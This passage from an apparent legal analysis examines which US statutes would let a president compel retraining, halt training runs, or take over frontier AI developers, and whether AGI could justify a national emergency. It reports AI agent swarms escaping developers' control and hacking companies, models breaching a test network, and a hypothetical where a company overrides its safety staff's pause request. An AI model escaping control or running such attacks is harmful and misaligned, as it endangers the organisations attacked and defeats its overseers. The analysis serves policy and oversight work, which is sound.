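An order to retrain a model is harder for the government to defend, because engineers would have to change the weights and the result would behave differently from anything the company sells. The government's best argument comes from the definition of "services" in *50 U.S.C. § 4552* (FindLaw), which includes any effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item. Retraining an important AI model could count as development. But the definition doesn't settle whether a company must perform a service it has never offered.

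A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, the rule that the executive branch needs clear authorization from Congress to claim powers of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts fill gaps in their procedures. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of the requests because Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The DPA explicitly lets the president compel companies, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did.

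Anthropic could also argue that forcing it to remove safeguards would violate the First Amendment, because training a model involves editorial choices and the company would be made to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression. Several justices questioned how far that protection extends, and it is unclear whether it covers training a model.

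Unlike the Pentagon, a president who feared that a model was dangerous would want government specialists to test it. If the company already sells access to the model, the government could place a priority order for that access and run many of its tests as any other customer could. Title I would be harder to use to get partly trained versions or internal logs, because the company doesn't sell those to anyone.

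Title VII may be more useful for this. It lets the president require reports, inspect a company's records, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. Officials could read the test results and question both the worried employee and the confident managers under oath. The company could object that the inspection has too little to do with administering the DPA, as critics could say of Biden's reporting rules. It could also object that the power to read its records doesn't include the power to run new experiments on its computers.

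The president could not easily use the act to make a dangerous model safer. An order to add safeguards, like an order to remove them, would require retraining, and the company could raise much the same objections to both.

If the government issued an order, the company would probably obey under protest and immediately ask a court to block it, according to Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher whom Rozenshtein cites. Disobeying would risk prosecution. But the government may not need to issue one, because a company that can't predict how a court would rule may agree to a deal first.

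### A halt: can a production law stop production?

Government lawyers who wanted to stop a training run would probably start with the president's power to allocate facilities, which include data centers. If the president can allocate a data center's use to whatever extent he thinks necessary, he could allocate none of it to the training run. Rationing has always involved denying things to people, as when the government reserved copper for weapons in the Korean War and other manufacturers had to do without it.

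Commerce Department regulations support this argument, because one kind of allocation order they describe, called a directive, can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item. The 1942 wartime order that closed most American gold mines also supports it, since that order relied on an earlier allocation power with similar wording.

The company's best reply is that rationing moves something scarce from one use to another, which a halt doesn't do. The gold mine order was meant to send miners and equipment to more useful mines. Congress' findings in the DPA similarly describe the "diversion of certain materials and facilities from ordinary use to national defense purposes". A halt would divert a data center's chips from ordinary use but leave them idle.

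The government could answer that preventing a catastrophe is a national defense purpose. The term can reasonably be read that way, but this reading would turn a law about supplying the armed forces into a general power to close dangerous businesses. It seems unlikely that Congress meant to create such a power in 1950 without mentioning it, so the company would have the better argument against a plain order to stop.

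The president might have more success by assigning the data center other work. Suppose a swarm of AI agents was attacking hospitals and banks, and the government needed enormous computing power to find and fix the flaws the agents were exploiting. The president could allocate the company's chips to that work, which would interrupt the training run and look like an ordinary use of the DPA.

That would work only while the government really needed the computing time. It would have to pay for that time, and a judge might become suspicious if the chips were idle most of the day. The company might also move its training run to another data center. A priority contract alone might not be enough, because Title I puts government orders ahead of a company's other contracts, and a company training a model for its own use isn't necessarily performing a contract for anyone.

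Title I also bans hoarding. Once the president designates a material as scarce, it is illegal to accumulate more of it than a business reasonably needs. The president could designate AI chips, but a frontier developer that uses its chips constantly could easily show that it needs them. The rule would be more useful against someone stockpiling unused chips.

A voluntary agreement might be a more realistic way to pause. Title VII allows such agreements, which Trump authorized for weapons manufacturers in June, and gives participants some protection from antitrust law. Without that protection, rivals that agreed to limit their output could be accused of running a cartel. Frontier developers might use an agreement to adopt common safety tests, or perhaps to stop training above a certain scale until they had solved a particular problem. Companies have so far used these agreements to increase supply,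 so an agreement to slow down would be new. It also wouldn't bind a company that refused to join.

### A takeover: the title that Congress removed

Title II of the original DPA allowed the president to take private property, but Congress let it expire on June 30, 1953 and formally repealed it in 2009. The official description at the top of the act still mentions requisitioning, but the act no longer authorizes it.

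The Defense Production Act once had a separate title on requisition, Title II, which seriously weakens the argument that the remaining titles let the president take over a company. If the power to allocate "facilities" already let him take possession of a factory or a data center, Congress would have had little need for Title II. The government could respond that allocation covers the use of property, while Title II covered taking it. That distinction might let the president reserve computing time at a company's data center, but it would not let him own the company, replace its managers or decide what its engineers build next.

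Copying the weights is a closer case. The president could place a priority order for a copy and offer to pay for it. For a company that sells only access, a copy of the weights would be a new product, far more valuable than anything it now sells. The argument would then be much the same as the one over retraining, except that the company would only have to hand over a file it already has. That makes the government's case somewhat stronger, but a judge would probably notice that handing over the file could mean handing over most of the company's value.

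The president can't use the Defense Production Act to make engineers stay, so a takeover under the act would work best if the company was willing. But a willing company could sign a contract with the government instead.

### When the act expires

Under a sunset clause, most of the DPA's powers expire on a set date unless Congress renews them. Congress has renewed parts of the act at least 53 times since 1950. It let the powers lapse in October and November 2025, then extended them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30, 2026.

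Trump could still use the act in October because Congress had extended it again. A stopgap funding bill passed in September moved the act's expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The bill became Public Law 119-103 on September 2, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Defense Production Act of 1950*.

By December 2, Congress had not passed another extension of the DPA, which expires on the same day as government funding. Lawmakers were working on a new stopgap funding bill that would last until late March, according to The Business Times' *Shutdown talks pick up as Democrats press to limit military action*. The main obstacle was a dispute over the war in Iran. Trapnell (2026) wrote in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that Congress had only a handful of working days left. The last stopgap extended the DPA, and the new one could easily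 do the same if Congress includes an extension.

Congress can also renew the act's powers retroactively after they lapse. The main powers lapsed in October 1990, and in August 1991 Congress renewed them, effective from October 20, 1990. It could do this again if a president had issued an order to an AI company during a lapse. But the Constitution forbids punishing people for something that wasn't a crime when they did it, so the company's managers probably could not be prosecuted for ignoring the order before the renewal.

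Four sections of the act never expire:

| Section | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| 104 | Forbids wage and price controls without approval from Congress, and limits forced work on chemical and biological weapons |
| 707 | Protects companies from liability for complying with an order under the act |
| 708 | Allows voluntary agreements between companies |
| 721 | Lets the president block certain foreign investments in American companies |

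A separate 1975 law also preserves the president's power under Title I to direct materials and services toward energy production. None of these surviving powers would let the president demand a report from an AI company, test its models or ration its chips. If the act lapsed on December 11, the president could still invite the frontier developers to agree on a pause, but he couldn't use the DPA to order one.

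## Which other existing powers could stop or take over AI development?

Outside the DPA, no statute clearly lets the president stop an American company from training a model in the United States. The government has more power over who may use a finished model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under export control law, and within hours the company withdrew its two strongest models from all customers worldwide.

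### IEEPA: is an American AI company foreign enough?

IEEPA, which Carter used to freeze Iranian assets, covers only threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. The threat must also be "unusual and extraordinary" and endanger national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president must declare a new emergency for each new threat, according to the United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*.

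AI agents that escaped from a lab in San Francisco would be hard to describe as a foreign threat. Chinese spies stealing a model's weights, or a hostile government using an American model for cyberattacks, would be much easier to describe that way, so White House lawyers would probably base the emergency declaration on foreign theft and misuse, even if the president was mainly worried about the model itself.

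Once the president has declared the emergency, section 1702 of the act lets him investigate or regulate dealings in property, block them during an investigation, or "direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" them. The dealings include acquiring, using, transferring, importing and exporting the property, and "use" of a chip could plausibly include training a model on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that these powers don't include imposing tariffs.

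All of this applies only to property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". A US developer has at least three foreign connections that the government might cite.

One is its investors, such as the Japanese company SoftBank, which has put a great deal of money into OpenAI. But a shareholder normally owns part of a company, not the company's computers or weights. The government would reply that "any interest" is very broad. In 2002, the Seventh Circuit let it freeze the assets of an Illinois charity, partly because the people who would benefit from the money were foreigners. An AI company that hopes to pay its investors a profit seems quite different from a charity that holds money for people abroad.

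Foreign customers are a better basis, though mostly for controlling sales. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues suggest in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that the government could require American labs to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. To stop a training run this way, the government would have to argue that foreigners already have an interest in an unfinished, unsold model.

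The third connection is chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Once a developer has paid for them, the manufacturer usually has no remaining interest in them, though a foreign lender might. The president could more easily block new imports, as Trump's August order on grid equipment does for certain suppliers. Blocking imports might prevent a future training run, but it wouldn't stop one that uses chips the developer already owns.

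IEEPA is more useful for requiring reports. The president can make anyone report under oath on dealings that involve foreign property, and hand over contracts, letters and other records. Biden's 2023 AI order relied on IEEPA for rules on cloud computing companies, which rent out computing power. The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have required those companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report deals that could let a foreigner train a powerful model suited to cyberattacks. The legal basis was an emergency over foreign hacking that Barack Obama declared in 2015. Bullock and colleagues note that this use of IEEPA was much less controversial than Biden's use of the DPA to get reports from American developers.

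The maximum prison sentence for willfully disobeying an order is also much longer under IEEPA (20 years) than under Title I of the DPA (one year).

The act is almost useless for a takeover. Blocking property freezes it without changing who owns it. The president may confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked by foreigners, and then only from foreigners who had a part in either. Even during a war, he couldn't use this power to take an American company's weights.

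### The exemption that saved TikTok

The president also can't use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", directly or indirectly. Congress added this exemption in 1988, after the government had seized magazines and books from countries under embargo. In 1994 it expanded the list of examples to include CD-ROMs and made the exemption apply "regardless of format or medium of transmission".

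In August 2020, Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, a video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The administration feared that China could collect data on Americans through the app and feed them propaganda. The Commerce Department then banned companies from doing five kinds of business with TikTok, such as offering it in app stores or hosting its data. Together, the bans would have shut the app down in the United States.

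Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app store ban on September 27, hours before it was due to start. The government had argued that it was only regulating transactions between businesses. But Nichols wrote that the purpose and effect of the ban was to reduce the number of American users to zero, so it regulated informational materials at least indirectly (quoted in Treasury & Risk, 2020).

A month later, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five prohibitions in a lawsuit by TikTok users. She found that the effect on the exchange of information was "in no way tangential", since more than 100 million Americans would lose the app. The American Society of International Law's *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* discusses her ruling. Nichols extended his own order to the other four prohibitions in December, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District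 of Columbia, 2020).

In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked a ban on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, because the ban raised serious First Amendment questions. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no practical substitute for the app. The users also argued that the ban exceeded IEEPA, but they did not win on that ground.

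These were all preliminary rulings, and Biden withdrew the orders in June 2021 before an appeals court could settle the issue. The exemption limits only what a president can do under IEEPA, so it didn't stop Congress from passing a law in 2024 that banned TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that law.

### Are model weights "informational materials"?

An AI company would argue that IEEPA's exemptions cover weights because weights are a digital file, the list of examples is open-ended and the format doesn't matter. The government would answer that people read books and watch films, but nobody can read weights, which are instructions for a computer. Bullock and colleagues make a similar point about the First Amendment and think it is unclear whether the exemptions cover a transfer of weights overseas.

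The company would have a better argument about the model's answers, which are mostly text that people read. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, concludes that the exemption makes IEEPA a weaker basis than export control law for cutting off foreign users. The government could reply that the Treasury Department, which enforces most sanctions, has long applied the exemption only to works that already exist, and a chatbot's answer doesn't exist until somebody asks for it.

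Selling a model abroad creates the clearest foreign interest, but the exemption may protect those sales. The exemption doesn't protect a training run in Texas, because nobody is importing or exporting anything, but it is also hard to find a foreign interest there.

### The emergency over Chinese AI

A president has already declared a national emergency that covers AI. Biden did so in August 2023 in Executive Order 14105, on the grounds that "countries of concern" were threatening national security by advancing in AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The order listed only China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as a country of concern. The Treasury rules that followed bar Americans from investing in certain Chinese AI developers, including those building models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

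Congress later wrote similar limits into the defense authorization act that Trump signed in December 2025, and extended them to other countries, such as Russia and Iran. Once the Treasury's rules under that act are in force, the limits will no longer depend on a president renewing an emergency every year.

The order is a useful precedent for treating AI as an emergency, but a limited one for controlling American developers, because it restricts American money going to China rather than what OpenAI or Anthropic may train in the United States.

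### Export controls and letters to single companies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for exports of sensitive technology without a declared emergency. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company immediately, without a public rule, by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. In August 2022, it used such a letter to restrict Nvidia's sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

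The letter to Anthropic, dated June 12, 2026, was far broader. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut off the models for everyone.

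The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which does not obviously justify cutting off users in Canada.

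It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights fit the law best, since anyone who receives them has the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign staff. A model's answer might also count as controlled technology if, for example, it explained how to build a cyberweapon. That would be a reason to block such answers, but the government could justify blocking all answers only if the company's filters didn't work.

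Remote access is the hardest to fit into export law. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring some remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets foreigners copy the technology, giving them access may count as an export. The Harvard Law Review essay is skeptical of this argument. People can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

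No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on the grounds that it exceeded both export law and IEEPA (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), but dropped the case after the models were available again. The department had lifted the controls on June 30, once Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity (The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed (Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*). It used its export powers to get commitments on reporting and oversight that it might not have been able to order directly.

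An export letter could bar a company's foreign engineers from working on a model, but it couldn't forbid their American colleagues from training it in an American data center. A company that depended on its foreign engineers might have to pause anyway. Rozenshtein worries that barring them could exclude some of the people best able to fix a dangerous model. A letter would also do little about a model whose weights were already public, because the rules generally don't cover published software.

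In November 2026, the department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It mainly requires licenses for chips going to data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported legislation to give it this kind of authority, and now appears to claim it already has it. The same rule removed model weights from the list of controlled technologies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Biden had added them in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced the listing. To control weights now, the department would have to list them again or write to individual companies.

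### Seizing equipment

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 grew out of the wartime powers over telephones and radio. It lets the president, after proclaiming a national emergency, close or take control of radio-emitting devices that could be used for navigation from more than five miles away. Congress chose this test in 1951 because it feared that enemy bombers would steer by American radio signals.

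Read literally, the section might cover many modern computers, but Bullock and colleagues think some AI servers would fall outside it because they send data through optical fiber. No president has tried to use it on computers, and a judge would probably be reluctant to apply a law about bombers to AI. The president has broader power over wire communications and can take control of facilities, but only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. Even then, he would have to show that a data center was a communications facility. Disconnecting the data center might cut off the model's users while training continued inside.

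A lesser-known law, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, might be a better basis for a takeover. If a company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorized only for the armed forces, the president can take possession of its plant and pay compensation. But the section covers "articles or materials" and doesn't mention services. A copy of a model's weights might qualify if Congress had authorized the military to buy one, but ordinary access to the model probably wouldn't.

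### Secrecy orders and nuclear secrets

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if publishing a patent on it would harm national security. The order normally lasts a year and is renewable, but during a declared national emergency it can stay in force until six months after the emergency ends. The government can issue an order only after someone applies for a patent, so the power wouldn't cover a training method that a company had kept to itself. Even where it applied, it would mostly limit what the company could tell others.

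The Atomic Energy Act restricts information on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, even when a private person works it out without seeing government secrets. A powerful model might work out this information from public sources. Bullock and colleagues describe how the Energy Department could declare that models failing certain safety tests are likely to produce such information, and then require permits for them. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a company that was about to break the rules.

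The department would have to prove that the company had "reason to believe" the information would harm the United States or help a foreign country, which is hard to do for a general-purpose model before anyone has used it. The order might also violate the First Amendment. In 1979, a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had put together from public sources, but the government dropped the case before an appeals court could review it. This power also covers only nuclear information, so it wouldn't help against a model that was good at hacking.

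### Cutting the power

Data centers need electricity to train AI, so the government might be able to stop training by cutting off their power. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power companies to generate or deliver electricity during a war or an emergency such as a shortage. The secretary decides whether there is an emergency and doesn't need the president to declare one.

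During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used this section to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers. In a severe shortage, the secretary might direct electricity away from a data center and toward homes and hospitals. But Congress wrote the section to maintain the power supply, so an order to cut off one AI company when the grid had plenty of power would look like a pretext. Such an order also might not work on a company that had built its own power plant.

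### Acting without a statute

If no statute fits, a president could claim authority directly from the Constitution, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. The claim would be most plausible during an attack. If AI agents running in one data center were shutting down hospitals, the president could disconnect the data center and say he was defending the country, and few people would object until the attack was over.

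It would be much harder to justify stopping a training run that hadn't hurt anyone yet, or keeping the company's weights after the attack had ended. Congress has passed many laws on when the government may take private property, and it let the DPA's requisition power expire. A president who claimed the same power would be acting against that history.

| Power | Reporting | Compelled access | Halt | Takeover |
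| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEPA | Yes, on foreign dealings | Records only | Perhaps foreign sales and new chips; weak for training at home | No |
| Export controls | Through license conditions or a deal | Through a deal | Foreign users and staff, though the law is unsettled | No |
| Communications Act, section 706 | No | Only by taking control of equipment | Doubtful | Doubtful; somewhat stronger in war |
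| Selective Service Act, section 18 | No | Perhaps a copy of the weights | No | Possible if the company refuses a valid military order |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Patent applications only | No | Disclosure only | No |
| Atomic Energy Act | Perhaps, through permits | Perhaps, through permits | Perhaps the release of a model that reveals nuclear secrets | No |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | No | No | Briefly, in a real power shortage | No |
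| Inherent presidential power | Weak | Weak | Plausible during an attack | Very weak |

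## Would building AGI count as an emergency?

A president could almost certainly declare a national emergency over AGI, and judges would probably not question whether the emergency was real. It is less clear whether the facts would justify the declaration. As of December 2026, the evidence points more to several specific dangers than to AGI development as a whole. The government might also learn of an emergency too late, because most of what outsiders know about the strongest models comes from the companies that build them.

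### What the law means by "emergency"

Congress deliberately left "emergency" undefined in the NEA. The House's version of the bill would have required the president to find that a declaration was essential to preserving the Constitution and to the country's common defense, safety or well-being. The Congressional Research Service's *Definition of National Emergency under the National Emergencies Act* (2019) says a Senate committee removed this wording because it was vague and might have given the president new power to declare emergencies. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, points out that the committee expected other statutes to settle when a president could declare an emergency.

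Some of those statutes do set conditions. One that Donald Trump used for his border wall applies only in an emergency "that requires use of the armed forces", and IEEPA requires a foreign threat. Many others mention only "war or national emergency", which may mean Congress had in mind a crisis as serious as a war.

A judge could use a dictionary to define "emergency". The Congressional Research Service did this and defined it as a sudden, unforeseen danger to the nation that requires prompt action to avoid disaster. AGI might not count as "unforeseen", since companies have said for years that they intend to build it. But a particular event can be sudden even if people have long predicted something like it, just as a hurricane can be an emergency even during hurricane season.

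Presidents have not limited emergencies to events that fit the dictionary definition. Of the four old emergencies that worried Congress in the 1970s, two were over the banking crisis of 1933 and the Korean War, but Richard Nixon had declared the other two over a postal strike and foreign trade. In 1917, Woodrow Wilson declared an emergency to suspend the eight-hour working day for people building an immigrant station in Baltimore. The senators who studied these declarations seem to have worried more about how long emergencies lasted than about whether they were real.

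Courts have mostly avoided deciding what counts as an emergency. In 2019, Trump declared an emergency to pay for the border wall, and Congress twice passed resolutions to end it, which he vetoed. When an environmental group sued, the court concluded that Congress had given judges no guidance for deciding what an emergency is. Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court*, expects judges to keep avoiding the question. The Supreme Court's 2026 tariff ruling limited what Trump could do under IEEPA without questioning whether there was an emergency. Plaintiffs often don't raise the issue, according to Asia Times.

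Judges defer to the president more on what has happened than on what a statute means. They have mostly rejected Trump's claim that a president can decide what "invasion" means but, as the Cato Institute complains, they often accept his word that one has occurred. So an AI company might persuade a judge that a statute doesn't cover its training run, but probably not that the president was wrong to be alarmed.

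### Do the facts justify one?

People have argued for declaring an AI emergency since at least 2023, when The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* suggested that the president could reasonably declare one immediately, if only to work out when a pause was needed. The essay started from an estimate that AI had a 5 percent chance of exterminating humanity, and noted that many people would refuse to cross a street at those odds. A risk that large is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that the danger is urgent.

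The argument for urgency rests mainly on speed. If AI systems start improving themselves, a worrying model could become uncontrollable in weeks, and Congress rarely passes a major law that quickly. Some mistakes would also be permanent, because nobody can recall stolen or published weights. There is also a military argument. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that does 5 to 10 years of military research in one year. Whoever controlled it might have new weapons before other countries could respond.

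The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency* argues against declaring an emergency now. It notes that people have feared thinking machines since the 1950s, and that some worried in 2019 about releasing GPT-2, a model that now seems basic. It also warns that declaring an emergency now could make people ignore a later, better-founded alarm, such as one about a widespread cyberattack. This warning is stronger than the comparison with past fears, because GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, while the agents of 2026 have broken into real companies.

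A better objection is that AGI is arriving gradually, and mostly inside American companies. Presidents have emergency powers because Congress can't always act in time, but Congress has had years to pass a law on AGI. If it has chosen not to, a president's disagreement with that choice isn't an emergency. Kranz similarly argues that energy demand that keeps growing for years is more of a "new normal" with no obvious end than an emergency.

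The usual reply is that presidents already declare emergencies over slow problems. Trump declared one over energy prices and supply in January 2025 and another that April over trade deficits, which he called "persistent" in the order. By June 2025, 30 of his 150 executive orders had cited an emergency power, according to an Associated Press count in ABC News' *The 911 presidency*.

The government has already treated AI as a reason for an emergency, but the worry was that AI wouldn't have enough electricity. Trump's energy emergency declaration cited the electricity needs of "the next generation of technology", and the Energy Department mentioned the growth of AI data centers when it ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open.

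These precedents would help a president defend an AGI declaration in court, but they don't make it any more justified, because the earlier emergencies were dubious too.

A president's other actions would also affect whether the claim of an emergency was credible. Kranz doubts the energy emergency partly because the administration blocked wind farms while saying the country was short of energy. Similarly, a president who halted one developer but let its rivals continue would struggle to convince anyone that AGI was the real concern.

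### What might trigger a declaration

A declaration would be easier to justify after a specific event. Some events would fit the ordinary meaning of an emergency, or IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat, much better than others:

| Possible trigger | Sudden? | Foreign? | What the president might want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system escapes its developer's control | Yes | Usually not | To shut it down and stop similar training |
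| Someone steals a model's weights | Yes | Often | To protect the remaining copies and other models |
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | No | No | To find out what the company has, and perhaps slow it down |
| A catastrophic cyberattack | Yes | Perhaps | To stop the attack and repair the damage |
| A rival country takes the lead | Usually not | Yes | To speed up American development |

AI systems have already escaped. OpenAI's swarm in July was one of several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, and the Cato Institute mentions swarms that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Trump didn't declare an emergency over any of them. A president would have more reason to declare one if an escaped system had copied itself to other computers and its developer couldn't shut it down.

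Some people at the frontier developers think worse is possible. At a Bay Area conference in October, one employee speculated that swarms could take hospital systems offline. Most people there seemed to doubt that the companies knew how to prevent escapes. This is one attendee's impression of private conversations, so it is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, but it suggests that the companies' own staff are not reassured.

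How much a thief would gain from stealing a model's weights depends on the model. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests AI models. It found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A thief who stole an already released model might therefore gain only a few months, although the institute cautioned that open models may not match the more recent jumps in ability.

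An unreleased model would be a more valuable target. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026 and was using them internally in early November. If a spy stole a model like that, the president might have to learn that it existed before responding to the theft.

The best outside evidence on AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most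 of the acceleration to AI.

In informal polls and interviews by METR, employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. Overall progress hadn't sped up nearly that much, so the employees may have overestimated, or the newest model may not have had time to affect the results.

People still directed the research. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could speed up further by default. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, so a member of Congress who read the public version would have to take much of it on trust.

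Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario that suggests roughly when such a speed-up might become an emergency. One generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times as fast, and the crisis begins with the next generation, which makes research about 10 times as fast. METR measured something slightly different, but Anthropic seems closer to the earlier stage. That gives the government a good reason to demand information or access, but a weaker reason to order a halt.

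A catastrophic cyberattack would be the least controversial emergency, and AI is making such an attack easier to carry out. On December 1, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had not deliberately planted a way into the network. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

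The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and warned that attackers could compromise some British companies' networks. An AI-powered hack had already disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

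An attack that shut down hospitals or power grids across the United States would easily justify declaring an emergency, but not necessarily controlling AGI development. Officials would need to know which model the attackers had used. Halting its developer's next training run wouldn't end the attack, though it might prevent a worse one later.

The evidence for a rival's lead is the weakest. In the British comparison, China's open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were close behind the American models in hacking. If China did pull ahead, a president would probably use emergency powers to build AGI faster. An American lead could be just as dangerous. Wasil and colleagues worry that China might see it as a threat to its survival as a great power, and that a war could start before anyone had finished building AGI.

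### Would the government know in time?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* works through three scenarios. In the first, a company uses a powerful new model to automate much of its research. Its safety staff ask for a pause, but managers refuse because a less careful competitor might catch up. Within a few days to a few months, the model is far more capable than the best human scientists, and employees no longer understand many of the experiments. Some want to warn the government but don't know whom to call.

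In the second scenario, the company does pause, and a foreign government steals the weights with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights because the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons appear to work, but within months someone finds a cheap way around them. In both cases the government can do little by then, so Wasil and colleagues recommend concentrating on prevention.

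For the first scenario, they propose that within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government should halt further development of the model, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. They expect it would then probably nationalize AI development and seek an agreement with China. The meeting would be easy to arrange, but the halt would be much harder because White House lawyers could spend most of the 48 hours looking for a statute that allows it.

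The warning also has to reach someone who understands it. A junior official might hear about a dangerous model and not know whom to tell. A senior official might immediately see the danger of a model that can design a virus, but not of one that is very good at AI research.

Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, a hotline with trained staff, and government auditors inside the companies, similar to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also want regular drills and written plans that specify what would trigger a response. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes using drills to measure how long it takes to stop a training run or withdraw a model.

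Since 2024, the government has lost its main legal source of warnings because Trump revoked Joe Biden's reporting rules. Even under those rules, a company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test didn't have to report it.

Voluntary disclosure has improved in the meantime. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its Astra model, which it had concluded only the night before. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access and has committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. This openness depends on the companies' cooperation. The public still learns about AI risks mainly from developers, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development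 amid slowdown calls*.

Good access doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. The AI Security Institute spent five months building its hardest network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it.

Outside checks also take time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on November 5, 16 weeks after that date. The delay probably did no harm in this case, but the whole crisis in the first scenario could be over in less time.

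The Cato Institute wants governors to declare an AI emergency only on objective, verifiable findings, not on a company's internal warning that no outsider has examined. This seems a sensible rule for presidents too, since a company might exaggerate the danger of a rival's model, or a president might want an excuse to punish a company. One proposed bill would make the government show a court an "imminent catastrophic risk" before blocking a model. But METR needed 11 weeks to study one cooperating company. To verify a warning and act on it within 48 hours, the government would need inspectors who already worked inside the companies and knew the models.

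## How far has the government gone with AI companies so far?

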